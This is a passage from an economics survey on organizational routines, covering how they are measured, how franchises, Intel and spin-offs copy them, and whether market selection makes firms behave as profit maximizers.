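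Surveys of management practices do not record the sequence of actions in a routine. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began the best-known series of these surveys. Interviewers ask plant managers open questions, such as how they track production and set targets, and score the answers from 1 to 5 against a fixed guide. This produces comparable figures for large numbers of firms, but the scores describe types of practice as managers report them, so two plants with the same score may do the work quite differently.

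Felin and Foss criticized the measurements of routines available in 2004. They noted that many studies ended up measuring individuals' characteristics, and they thought one attempt to measure routines indirectly had captured economies of scale. Detailed logs address part of this criticism because they record the order in which several people act, but they do not show whether that order comes from habit, instructions or sensible responses to the work. Cohen, citing Herbert Simon, observes that if people simply optimized, their behaviour would stay the same while circumstances stayed the same, and change quickly when circumstances changed. A long run of identical sequences is therefore weak evidence of a routine unless circumstances changed during the run, as they did in the card game when the problem was altered.

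### One routine or many

Feldman and Pentland added a complication by distinguishing two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they say "this is how we hire". The performative aspect is what particular people do when they hire someone on a particular occasion. Performances vary with circumstances, and a variation that works may change people's idea of the pattern. A routine can therefore change as people carry it out, even if no manager redesigns it and no crisis forces the firm to search for an alternative.

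The distinction makes routines harder to count. Suppose Ames's bakers all describe the night's work as mixing, resting, shaping and baking, but a log of a hundred nights contains 17 different sequences, because cold dough needs a second rest and a late delivery changes the order. There is one routine if we go by the bakers' description and 17 if we count every distinct sequence. Grouping sequences by edit distance gives a number in between, which depends on the maximum distance allowed within a group. The bakers may also disagree about the pattern, since the apprentice's idea of it may leave out half of what the head baker does.

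Hodgson's definition of a routine as a stored capacity suggests a partial solution. If Egidi is right about his card players, a small set of rules can generate many sequences, and a researcher who knows the temperature of the dough might find that one rule produces most of the 17. Finding the rule means recording the circumstances as well as the actions, and preferably seeing how people respond when the circumstances change. Researchers can do this, but they need access, time and sometimes an experiment that a firm has little reason to allow.

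Routines are therefore difficult to measure mostly because of the work involved. With enough observation, and codes fixed in advance, a researcher can establish whether a particular way of working has persisted, whether another site shares it and whether it survives a change of staff. Counting routines is difficult in principle, because the number in a bakery, for example, depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries, and more data will not reveal a correct number. Economists can follow a practice they have defined, such as the oxygen process in steelmaking, from firm to firm, but they cannot list all of a firm's routines as biologists can list an organism's genes.

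## Evidence that routines are copied between units and firms

If a baker leaves Ames, opens a shop across the street and makes equally cheap loaves, she may have taken Ames's routine with her. But she may also be an exceptionally good baker, which is why Ames hired her. Both shops may have the same low rents or the same loyal customers, or she may have bought the same oven. Researchers studying inheritance have to separate these explanations, which is easiest inside a single company, where they know which unit is the original and which units are meant to copy it.

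### Franchise chains

Winter and the management scholar Gabriel Szulanski set out a theory of deliberate copying in *Replication as Strategy* (2001). They observed that companies in more than 60 industries grow by opening many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. Such a company first works out a business model and then reproduces it on a large scale. Ideally it would reproduce what they call the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss 2009) explains this as the full and correct specification of which features are worth copying and where they work best. Nobody knows the specification in advance, so the company works from a template that approximates it. If Ames opened a second bakery, it might copy the recipe and the shift rota but not a draughty window, unaware that the draught kept the dough from rising too fast. Copying everything guards against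 such mistakes, but it also means copying some things that do no good.

*Reproducing knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2007; full paper 2012) tested this advice on a large American chain of business-service shops. The details are in *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. Of nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, 111 closed. Headquarters recommended 12 products and a share of revenue for each, from 36 percent for the first down to 2 percent for the last. A departure of one standard deviation from this mix doubled an outlet's likelihood of closing, after controls for size, past growth, change of ownership and nearby competitors. An unusually high share of revenue from products outside the list had a similar effect. About one outlet in 22 closed, so most would survive even at double the usual risk.

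All the outlets had the same brand and the same template, so neither can explain why some closed and others did not, but differences between their customers might. A shop near a college will sell more photocopies whatever its owner does. The researchers answer that departures from the template tended to occur at outlets selling products outside the list, which suggests that the owners had changed the business on purpose. But an owner in trouble may add greeting cards out of desperation, in which case the trouble caused the departure. A careless owner may also neglect the template and run the shop badly in other ways. The control for past growth only partly addresses these problems. Sales figures are also an indirect measure of a routine, since they record what customers bought and not who did what in the shop. The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not tell whether the outlets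 that followed the template most closely were the most profitable.

*Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) compared 23 countries in which a local investor had bought the right to build a national network of Mail Boxes Etc. shops. The company gave each investor a 52-week growth plan with 335 steps. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, networks whose investors followed about 33 more steps, or a tenth of the plan, grew by 20 more shops over eight years. An investor who followed the whole plan would have gained 163 more shops than the average investor, who followed about half of it. The relationship is not linear, since at 20 shops per tenth, the remaining half of the plan would add only 100. The larger figure presumably depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

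The Austrian investor thought the plan unsuitable for Austria and recruited better-educated shop owners. They wanted higher returns than the shops could provide, and growth slowed. The Canadian investor also had doubts but copied the plan exactly for four years before adapting it, and built the company's second-largest network. Two hand-picked cases prove little. The statistical result is also weak evidence because investors are more likely to depart from an American plan in countries that differ from America, where the plan might have worked less well even if they had followed it. Each investor also carried out the plan only once, whereas routines are repeated, so the study is better evidence for the value of following a proven recipe than for claims about routines.

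### Intel's identical factories

The chipmaker Intel required its plants to copy one another exactly. Craig Barrett, who ran its manufacturing at the time, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that before the change Intel had about six large plants, which nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". Barrett told 21 senior manufacturing executives that every plant would now look the same and run the same recipe. When one asked whether they could vote on it, he said yes, but that he had 22 votes. The plants came to share even their paint and floor tiles. The episode fits Nelson and Winter's idea of a truce, because each plant manager had had undisputed control of a plant, and it took an order from above to end that arrangement.

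Intel's problem was that a written recipe does not contain everything needed to run a chip plant. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, describe how yield, the share of output good enough to sell, falls when a process moves from the development laboratory to mass production. Engineers then spend months closing the gap between the recipe and what the plant does. Meanwhile they also want to improve the recipe, and each improvement makes some of what the plant has learned irrelevant. The model that Terwiesch and Xu built to analyse this conflict has, in simplified form, the equation

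K = K₀ + a × (learning effort so far) − b × (recipe changes so far)

where K is the plant's knowledge of how to run its current recipe, K₀ is what it knew at the start, a is the speed of learning and b is the disruption that a change causes. Yield rises steeply with K at first and then levels off, so losing some knowledge costs a plant most when it has little. Changes to the recipe lower the cost per chip in the long run. Terwiesch and Xu show that a plant may do best by freezing the recipe at first, even if changes are free. This happens when the plant starts with little knowledge and learns with difficulty, and when the product has a short life and fast-growing demand.

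Intel's own record fits the model. In the last generation of chips before Copy Exactly, yields dropped when production moved out of the development plant. In a later generation made under the policy, yields at the new plants continued along the development plant's curve. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, reports that uncontrolled changes by engineers had limited output in the earlier generation and that copying raised it in three later ones. Gasser worked for Intel, and the Intel Foundation paid for part of Terwiesch and Xu's research. The comparison is also between different years. By 1990 Intel had trained its whole workforce in statistical process control, the use of measurements to detect when a machine is drifting, and this alone should have improved yields.

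Because the plants belong to one company, able founders and different customers cannot explain the improvement. Technology can explain it, since Intel copied equipment and recipes along with ways of working, and nobody tested what each contributed. Copy Exactly is also consistent with optimizing theories, because Terwiesch and Xu derive the policy from profit maximization. The drop in yield before Intel adopted it is harder for static theory to explain, since the plants already had the formula. A drawback of the policy was that Intel had to fill new plants with outdated equipment. Most of its competitors knew about Copy Exactly and declined to adopt it.

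### Spin-offs and their parents

Copying between firms matters more to a theory of industries. The best data on it concern spin-offs, which are new firms whose founders previously worked for another firm in the same industry. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, Klepper (2007) collected the origin, location and years of production of every firm that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. He attributed the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early entrants and the many successful spin-offs that their employees founded nearby. More successful firms had more successful spin-offs, as we would expect if founders take good routines with them. Economists have since applied the idea to the semiconductor firms of Silicon Valley.

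However, longevity is a poor measure of inheritance, because a parent and its spin-off may both last 20 years and work in completely different ways. Felin and Foss's point about self-selection also applies here, since the best car companies could hire the most talented engineers. A former Ford manager may also have found it easier to raise money. A stronger test would compare what the firms did, for example whether spin-offs made their own engines when their parents did. Even then, a researcher would have to rule out the possibility that the firms made the same choice because they had the same local suppliers.

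If Detroit itself had been the advantage, firms there without a successful local parent should have prospered too, and Klepper concluded from his data that the usual benefits of clustering were not the cause. But Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011), in *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, fitted a model with both spin-offs and local advantages to the industry's history and found that both mattered, though local advantages mattered more. In particular, the local economy and related industries helped new car firms to start. *Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, also re-examines Klepper's explanation, which it describes as resting mainly on firm survival. The contribution of spin-offs to Detroit's rise is therefore unsettled, and the contribution of inherited routines is even less settled.

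Law firms in Silicon Valley offer a cleaner comparison in one respect, because they share a profession and a location, so location cannot explain why some did better than others. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips 2002) traced the founding of these firms from 1946 to 1996 and argued that founders transfer both resources and routines from the firms they leave. Phillips found that the transfer improved the new firm's chances of survival and worsened the parent's. The harm to the parent suggests that something other than routines was moving, since a firm can keep using its way of preparing a case after a departing lawyer copies it, but loses any client the lawyer takes.

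In later work, Phillips linked women's chances of advancement in a new law firm to the gender hierarchy of its parent. This is closer to direct evidence of inheritance because it compares a particular feature of the two organizations. A founder's talent also does not explain why women advance in one firm and not another. But founders may have chosen employers who shared their attitudes, or kept clients who did.

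### The companies that imitated IBM

Firms that imitate a rival from outside must do without most of its people. Before the Second World War, IBM leased mechanical accounting machines, and its salesmen passed customers' problems to a factory in Endicott, New York, which built new combinations of equipment to solve them. Usselman (1993), in *IBM and its Imitators*, argues that early computers required this same exchange between sales, engineering and production, and that IBM therefore held about 85 percent of the American market by the mid-1950s. General Electric and RCA brought out similar lines of computers but eventually gave up. Usselman thinks they lacked experience selling complex products to business people who were not engineers, though he calls this speculative because he knew of no detailed study of either company's computer production.

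British Tabulating Machines made and leased IBM's machines in Britain under licence until 1949, so it had the technology and nominally the same business. But it never met IBM's sales targets, and it lacked IBM's skill in turning customers' requests into new products. In 1968 the British government merged it with most of the country's other computer makers to form ICL, modelled on IBM, and the new firm's products repeatedly disappointed. The case suggests that a firm can copy technology without copying the routines that made it profitable. However, British businesses were also less eager to buy data-processing equipment, and Usselman suspects that weak demand had held the company back from the start.

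Japanese firms raised their share of Japan's computer market from 18 percent in 1961 to 54 percent in 1966. The government had obtained licences to IBM's technology, but it had also put a 25 percent duty on imported computers, made public bodies buy Japanese machines and supported a company that leased them to businesses. Usselman believes firms such as Fujitsu built up abilities like IBM's by competing for orders in this market. If so, they developed similar routines without inheriting them. Protection might also have produced much of the gain in market share without any change in routines.

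Usselman presents the history as a test of Nelson and Winter's theory and thinks the theory passes remarkably well. But he already knew that IBM had won when he decided which of its abilities had mattered. In the 1950s Mervin Kelly, a former research director of Bell Labs, also reasoned from what companies were good at, and predicted that RCA and General Electric would dominate because they made their own components. A theory that firms succeed through their established capabilities is compatible with both Kelly's prediction and IBM's success.

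Imitation from outside sometimes works. Barrett made about 20 trips to Japan in the mid-1980s, when Japanese chipmakers were beating Intel on cost and quality, and sent planeloads of colleagues to tour the factories. They concluded that the Japanese were applying ordinary engineering discipline and statistics, not a secret method. By 1990, Barrett says, Japanese executives were visiting Intel to see its methods. The practices Intel copied were unusually easy to put into words, and a course could teach much of them. British Tabulating Machines, by contrast, needed habits of cooperation between salesmen and engineers that no licence could supply.

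### How faithful copies are

Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, conclude that copying takes effort and may fail even when a firm has written down the core of what it does. Copies also deteriorate. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022) uses monthly records of 2,444 franchise outlets, almost certainly from the chain that Winter and colleagues studied. Contracts required every outlet to offer 13 standard products and services, but many did not offer them all. The chain's 72 area managers both opened new outlets and checked on existing ones. When a manager opened outlets faster, existing outlets in the area offered fewer of the standard products. The effect was weaker at more experienced outlets. The researchers admit that counting products is a coarse measure. They observed the same areas for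 eleven years, so lasting differences between areas are unlikely to explain the result.

This complicates Nelson and Winter's models of market selection, which assume that a firm copies its own routines perfectly. In the franchise chain, growth made the copies less accurate, and only supervision, which genes don't need, kept them close to the original.

Staff may also change a routine while they copy it. *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) draws on three years of observation at an electronics company that was transferring production of a computer server between sites. The staff kept two ways of working side by side, one for matching the original and one for improving on it, and shifted the balance between them during the transfer. D'Adderio notes that most earlier research had looked at simple organizations such as food franchises, where there is less to gain from changing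 the original.

Within firms, the evidence favours accurate copying early on, when a template has already worked elsewhere and nobody knows which parts of it matter. The advantage appears to be temporary, since it faded after eight years at Mail Boxes Etc., and Intel let its engineers modify a process once yields were high. There is no comparable evidence on copying between firms, because the studies of spin-offs and of IBM's imitators did not measure how closely anyone copied. *How Much to Copy?* notes that researchers commonly assume, often tacitly, that imitating successful firms helps. Klepper's own theory gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that employees found spin-offs because they disagree with their employers, so some of Detroit's successful spin-offs may have succeeded because they rejected some of their former employers' practices.

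## Whether market selection makes firms act as profit maximizers

Firms need revenue to stay in business, however they come by their routines. If competition eliminated every firm that failed to maximize profit, economists could ignore routines and keep the textbook theory, because the surviving firms would act as it predicts. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman made arguments of this kind in the early 1950s. Economists often treat their arguments as the same, but Alchian claimed much less than Friedman.

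### What Alchian and Friedman argued

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, starts from the fact that managers can't know the future. Each plan a manager might choose has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a better average result but could also lose more money, telling the manager to maximize profit doesn't settle which to choose. Markets still keep the firms that make profits and eliminate those that make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so the survivors may earn less than the maximum possible profit.

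Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be. If the petrol moves to another road, so does the traffic, although no traveller has changed route. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls. Textbook theory predicts a change in the same direction. But Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in concluding that firms converge on the best possible action, since the market can select only from what firms have tried.

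In his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of maximization. He allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or chance. But he argued that when it happens to match what a rational and informed maximizer would do, the firm prospers and gains the resources to expand. When it does not, the firm loses resources and survives only if outsiders put more in. Blume and Easley (2002) quote this passage in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* before testing the argument.

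Alchian's argument assumes only that firms differ and that profit is linked to survival. Friedman's also assumes that a firm loses resources whenever it falls short of maximum profit, which is usually untrue. A bakery that earns 8 percent on its capital when it could earn 12 is still making money. The assumption becomes true once competition has pushed the price down to the lowest achievable cost, because any firm with a higher cost then makes a loss. Friedman therefore needs a reason to think that industries reach that point. The economist Stephen Enke had offered one in 1951. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, quotes him as saying that under active competition in the long run, only firms that have come close to the optimum by luck or skill will earn the profits they need to survive.

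### Winter's conditions

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) built simple models of an industry to find out when Friedman's conclusion follows. He distinguished a firm's actions from the decision rules that produce them, such as "bake as many loaves as the ovens hold". The distinction draws partly on the work of Edith Penrose, an economist who objected in 1952 that selection could not work on the random behaviour Alchian had imagined.

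Like routines in general, these rules must last long enough for selection to make the better ones more common. Some firms must also already be maximizing. If the best method in use in the bakery town costs $1.80 a loaf, competition can push the price down only to $1.80, even if a $1.60 method is possible but nobody has thought of it. The more profitable firms must also reinvest their profits to grow, and conditions must stay the same long enough for them to win. Tokumaru, summarizing Winter's argument, notes that an inferior rule can also remain common if enough new firms keep entering with it.

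The growth of successful firms can upset those conditions. If firms whose method uses a lot of butter grow, butter becomes more expensive, and their method may stop being the most profitable. Penrose had raised a similar problem for Alchian's economist, who is supposed to know what it takes to survive. When the market changes, firms react, other firms react to them, and nobody can predict all of these reactions.

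Nelson and Winter addressed these issues in their 1982 book with the idea of a selection equilibrium, in which every firm still producing breaks even after paying a normal return on capital, so none expands or contracts. If firms also satisfice, none of them is looking for a better method.

Friedman's conclusion seems to hold in this equilibrium, because the survivors do what a maximizer with the same methods would do at the going price. But they may follow different rules. Suppose Ames and a newcomer, Dunn, can both make a loaf for $1.80. Flour and wages cost $1.40, and the other 40 cents covers ovens and premises, which they pay for whether they bake or not. Ames bakes only when the price covers flour and wages, while Dunn always fills its ovens. At a price of $1.80 both bake at full capacity and break even, so selection favors neither.

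If the price falls to $1.20, Ames stops baking and loses 40 cents for each loaf it could have made, while Dunn carries on and loses 60 cents on each. An economist who watched both bakeries at $1.80 and concluded that they were maximizers would wrongly predict that Dunn would stop too. This is a serious weakness because economists use the theory mainly to predict how firms respond to changes in prices, wages or taxes. Selection could eliminate Dunn's rule only if low prices were frequent or prolonged.

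### Profit, reinvestment and growth

The most profitable firm may not grow fastest. Suppose a product sells at 10, and each unit of yearly output requires 10 of capital. Firm A has a unit cost of 8 and reinvests 20 percent of its profit. Firm B has a unit cost of 9 and reinvests everything. Then

growth of A = 0.2 × (10 − 8) / 10 = 4 percent a year

growth of B = 1.0 × (10 − 9) / 10 = 10 percent a year

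If A and B start at the same size, after 20 years A grows to 2.19 times its original capacity and B to 6.73 times. B then holds about 75 percent of their combined capacity, and the industry's average cost has risen from 8.50 to 8.75.

The example assumes that the price stays at 10. If capacity grows faster than demand, the price will fall, which hurts B more because its margin is thinner. At a price of 9.25 both firms grow by 2.5 percent a year, and at lower prices A grows faster. So if demand grows by less than 2.5 percent a year, A eventually takes over, and if demand grows faster, B keeps its lead. Selection for efficiency is therefore weaker in a fast-growing industry, at least when firms can grow only from their own profits.

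Blume and Easley prove that when firms depend on their own earnings in this way, a firm's survival depends on its rate of return and on its owner's patience, which determines how much the owner saves. If owners are equally patient, a maximizer drives out any non-maximizer that has the same technology but keeps earning a return well below the maximizer's, which supports the first half of Friedman's argument. But if the maximizer's owner is less patient, a rival whose return is nearly as high can drive the maximizer out.

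The second half of the argument, that the industry ends up in the textbook's equilibrium, can fail even when all owners are equally patient. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that people use together. For each unit of input, one efficient firm makes 1 unit of the first good and 0.1 of the second, and another makes 0.05 and 1. Two other firms are inefficient: a third makes 0.9 and 0.15, and a fourth makes 0.3 and 0.7. If the two efficient firms split a unit of input 30 to 70, for instance, they would make 0.335 and 0.73, more of both goods than the fourth firm makes.

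When consumers buy the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, however, a small glut of either good makes its price collapse. The specialists then swing between large profits and large losses. In the simulations, both efficient firms disappear and both inefficient firms survive once a 10 percent change in relative prices shifts the proportions people buy by only about 1 percent. The inefficient firms presumably survive because their more mixed output protects them from the swings. In one such market, a newcomer with the first firm's efficient method failed even though it began with a third of the industry's capital. Few pairs of goods are this hard to substitute, so the example shows a possible outcome, not a typical one. Saint-Paul, in *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?*, finds a related trade-off in a model where more successful firms multiply faster. Stronger selection brings the mix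 of firms closer to the best mix at a given date but tends to make the whole economy less stable.

### Whether markets favour accurate investors

Outside investors might solve the problem by lending to firm A. But if all investors forecast correctly, they never finance an inferior firm, so there are none for selection to remove. If some forecast badly, inferior firms survive as long as those investors have money. Selection then depends on whether markets take wealth away from people with inaccurate beliefs.

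In one important case they do. Suppose two traders bet every day on whether it will rain, and the true chance is 50 percent. One trader believes this, and the other thinks the chance is 70 percent. Each stakes all their money, split between rain and dry weather according to their beliefs, and those who bet on the right outcome share the pot in proportion to their stakes. On a rainy day the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.5/0.7, and on a dry day by 0.5/0.3. Over one day of each, it is multiplied by

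(0.5 / 0.7) × (0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 1.19

A trader with accurate beliefs who starts with half the money has nearly 99 percent of it after 25 rainy days and 25 dry ones.

Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) proves a result of this kind for people who choose how much to save, provided they are equally patient. Patience matters for the same reason it did for firms. If the accurate trader spent 10 percent of their wealth each day and the inaccurate one spent nothing, the inaccurate one would end up with almost all the wealth.

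The result also depends on complete markets, in which people can trade a contract on every event that might matter. In such markets, anyone with a mistaken belief will bet on it and lose. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a contract that pays out if, say, Burke's new foreman proves incompetent. Blume and Easley show that without complete markets, people with mistaken beliefs can last. In one of their examples, the first of two investors always puts an eighth of their money into a wasteful technology. The second makes forecasts that would be correct if everyone shared them, but ends up with all the wealth only if they start with more than 99.9 percent of it. This is because the first investor happens to put the other seven eighths into a technology that pays well, since the second underfunds it. Blume and Easley chose the second investor's behaviour to produce this outcome,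 and they note that similar rules can produce the opposite one.

### Surviving bad years

The firms discussed so far have predictable profits. When profits depend on luck, the policy that earns owners the most may differ from the one that keeps a firm in business. Blume and Easley credit this finding to the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner.

Suppose, for example, that a firm gains $1 million in a good year and loses $1 million in a bad one, and that 60 percent of years are good. The firm fails when its cash runs out. If it starts with $5 million and never pays its owners, its chance of ever failing is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13 percent. If it pays out everything above $5 million, it is certain to fail eventually, because a long enough run of bad years will come. But owners who prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year do best when the firm pays out everything above some limit, and a firm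 that never pays them is worth nothing to them. After a few centuries, most of the survivors would be firms that had hoarded cash at their owners' expense.

Ulrich Witt, the critic of generalized Darwinism, found something similar in a simulation that Tokumaru describes. The maximizing firms were the most profitable, but they kept almost no spare capacity, and they failed after unexpected changes in demand more often than firms that followed cruder rules did.

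A long life is therefore poor evidence that a firm maximizes profit, and it may not even be evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand. To judge from a hundred-year-old company's age whether it was well run, we would need to know how many others started out and what risks they took.

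### Gaining by hurting rivals

Selection can also favour a firm that deliberately gives up profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 13 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is 5 and each earns 4 × (5 − 1) = 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for two profit maximizers. If one firm makes 6 units instead, the price falls to 3, and its profit drops to 12 while its rival's drops to 8. If profits pay for growth, the firm that did not maximize will now grow faster. If each firm also had overheads of 10, that firm would earn 2 and its rival would make a loss of 2.

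Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls such behaviour spiteful and argues that because of it, Friedman's claim does not hold in general. A spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. The argument requires the firm to have market power, meaning that it can move the price on its own. In a town with a hundred bakeries, one that baked too much would lose money and barely affect any one rival.

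Imitation can produce the same result without any spite. If the second firm notices that the first earned 12 to its own 8, it may copy the output of 6. The price then falls to 1 and both earn nothing. If one of them experiments by cutting its output to 3, the price rises to 4 and the experimenter earns 9, the most it can earn while its rival produces 6. But the rival earns 18, so an experimenter that copies success will go back to 6. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proves that when a fixed number of firms tend to copy success and occasionally experiment, in the long run they all produce the output that would maximize profit if they could not affect the price. The industry looks like textbook perfect competition, although any one of these firms could earn more by producing less.

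With the same numbers, a maximizer can do badly against an imitator. If the imitator makes 6, the maximizer's best response is to make 3, so the maximizer earns 9 and the imitator 18. The imitator has no reason to change, and it gains because it does not cut its output in response to its rival. Schipper (2005), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, finds that imitators do better than maximizers in the long run in markets of this type, where firms choose quantities and the total sets the price.

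These results depend on the firms having identical costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that even a slight difference in costs overturns Vega Redondo's theorem. In the model, the firms then spend some time at every outcome in which they all produce the same amount. But when the researchers ran the market as an experiment with people, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well, so the theorem's prediction seems to hold more widely than its proof justifies.

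### The case for "as if"

Defenders of the textbook theory can accept most of this, because Friedman's main claim was that theories should be judged by their predictions. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming he works out the geometry, even if he can't do the mathematics. In the same way, an economist may assume that firms act as if they maximized profits, provided the predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. Exceptions involving chaotic prices or two-firm markets don't matter much to someone who wants to know how a flour tax will affect the price of bread. On this view, critics have to offer a theory that predicts better over as wide a range of questions.

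Some of the textbook's predictions also need very little rationality, as Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). Suppose households each have $100 and divide it at random between bread and everything else. On average they spend $50 on bread, which buys 25 loaves at $2 each. If the price doubles, they buy 12.5. Demand falls because the same money buys less bread, even though households still choose at random. Becker made a similar argument about firms, which cannot make losses forever. His result makes the textbook's predictions about the direction of change more secure, but it also means that their success is not evidence that anyone maximizes.

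Real managers seek profit, copying what works and dropping what fails rather than acting at random, so selection only has to correct the errors that remain. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, defend Alchian's approach by arguing that economists can model firms as if they maximized profit because markets favour the firms best suited to them. This is the most persuasive version of the case because it relies on both search and selection. But trial and error has limits. Alchian compares the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager also cannot tell whether profits rose because of the new method or because the market improved.

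Winter accepts that profit maximization can be a useful approximation, but says that a good theory of the firm should explain when it is one. In Friedman's own example, a compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost as if there were no air, but a feather does not. Physicists can say in advance which objects fit the formula that ignores air, because they have a theory of air resistance. Friedman wrote that specifying the circumstances in which a hypothesis works is an essential part of the hypothesis. He did not do this for maximizing firms, and Winter's conditions are a first attempt to do it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans also concluded that if selection is the reason for believing in maximization, economists should "postulate that basis itself" and derive maximization only where it follows.

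On this reading, treating firms as profit maximizers is a reasonable approximation in an industry with many firms, stable conditions, easily copied methods and plenty of reinvestment. It predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size or speed. It is least reliable when firms face something new, because they may have survived with rules that happened to suit the old conditions. How much of the economy meets Winter's conditions depends partly on how much faster profitable firms grow than their rivals, which economists can measure.

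## How strongly markets select among firms in practice

In the bakery town, Ames grew by 10 percent a year for every 20 cents of profit on a loaf. That rate was invented, but economists can estimate one for real industries. They usually start from the replicator equation, a rule by which a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. For firms it reads

change in a firm's share = b × its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

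Fitness is whatever the market rewards, which economists usually measure by productivity or profit. The average weights each firm by its share, and b is the strength of selection. Ames starts with a third of the town's loaves and a cost 20 cents below the average, so in the first year its share grows by 10 percent, from 33.3 to 36.7 percent. As Ames expands, it counts for more in the average and its lead shrinks, so in the second year its share grows by 9.3 percent.

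Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, traces the equation to the biologist R. A. Fisher, who used it in 1930 to model natural selection. If every firm's fitness stays constant, average fitness rises until only the fittest firm is left. Each year it rises by b times the variance in fitness, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For the bakeries, this lowers the average cost of a loaf by 1.3 cents in the first year. If the gaps between the bakeries were twice as wide, the average cost would fall four times as fast.

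Modellers often choose a low b because, as Windrum explains, buyers cannot compare every product, and very fast selection would remove firms that might still have found something better. Neither reason is evidence of how large b is in real markets, or of whether the equation describes them at all.

### Differences in productivity

Firms differ enough in productivity that selection among them could have a large effect. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. He also cites a 2009 study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who found average ratios of more than 5 to 1 in China and India.

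The gaps also last. A plant that is ahead this year keeps, on average, 60 to 80 percent of its lead next year. At 70 percent, about half the lead remains after two years. Plants' positions are a good deal more stable than this average suggests, since those near the top of their industry tend to stay there in later years.

These gaps, like the cost differences between the three bakeries, are hard to reconcile with static theory but not with dynamic equilibrium theory. However, Fisher's formula implies that selection should quickly improve industries with gaps this wide unless b is very small.

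### Splitting up productivity growth

An industry's productivity is the average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their shares. It rises when firms improve, when better firms gain share from worse ones, and when better firms enter or worse ones leave. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, set out a way to separate these contributions.

Suppose an industry has two firms with equal shares and productivity of 1 and 2, so the average is 1.5. A year later their productivity is 1.1 and 2.2, and their shares are 0.4 and 0.6. The average is now 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.76, a rise of 0.26, which divides as follows:

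within firms: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15

between firms: (1 − 1.5) × (−0.1) + (2 − 1.5) × 0.1 = 0.10

joint: 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

The first line is what the industry would have gained if shares had stayed the same. The second multiplies each firm's change in share by how far its productivity started above or below the average, and is the part usually credited to market selection. The third is positive because the firm that improved more also gained share. A new firm would add its share times its distance above the old average. For example, a new firm with a tenth of the industry and a productivity of 2 would add 0.1 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.05. A firm below the old average also adds to the gain when it leaves.

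Foster and colleagues compared earlier studies of the United States, Taiwan, Colombia and Israel, and found that estimates of how much productivity growth came from changes within plants varied widely. The share ranged from 23 to 100 percent for total factor productivity and from 79 to 120 percent for labour productivity. (A figure above 100 means that the other components together were negative.) Some of the spread comes from differences in the years studied. In American manufacturing, the contribution from within plants was negative from 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, and large and positive over the next five years. Foster and colleagues infer that weak plants shrink or close in recessions, which raises the industry's average even while the surviving plants do badly.

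Reporting errors can also distort these estimates. If a plant overstates its hours of work one year, it looks larger and less productive than it is. When the error disappears the next year, its productivity seems to jump while its share falls, so the joint term is too low and the contribution from within plants is too high. Using each firm's average share over the two years reduces the problem. In the example above, this splits the joint term equally, giving 0.155 within firms and 0.105 between them.

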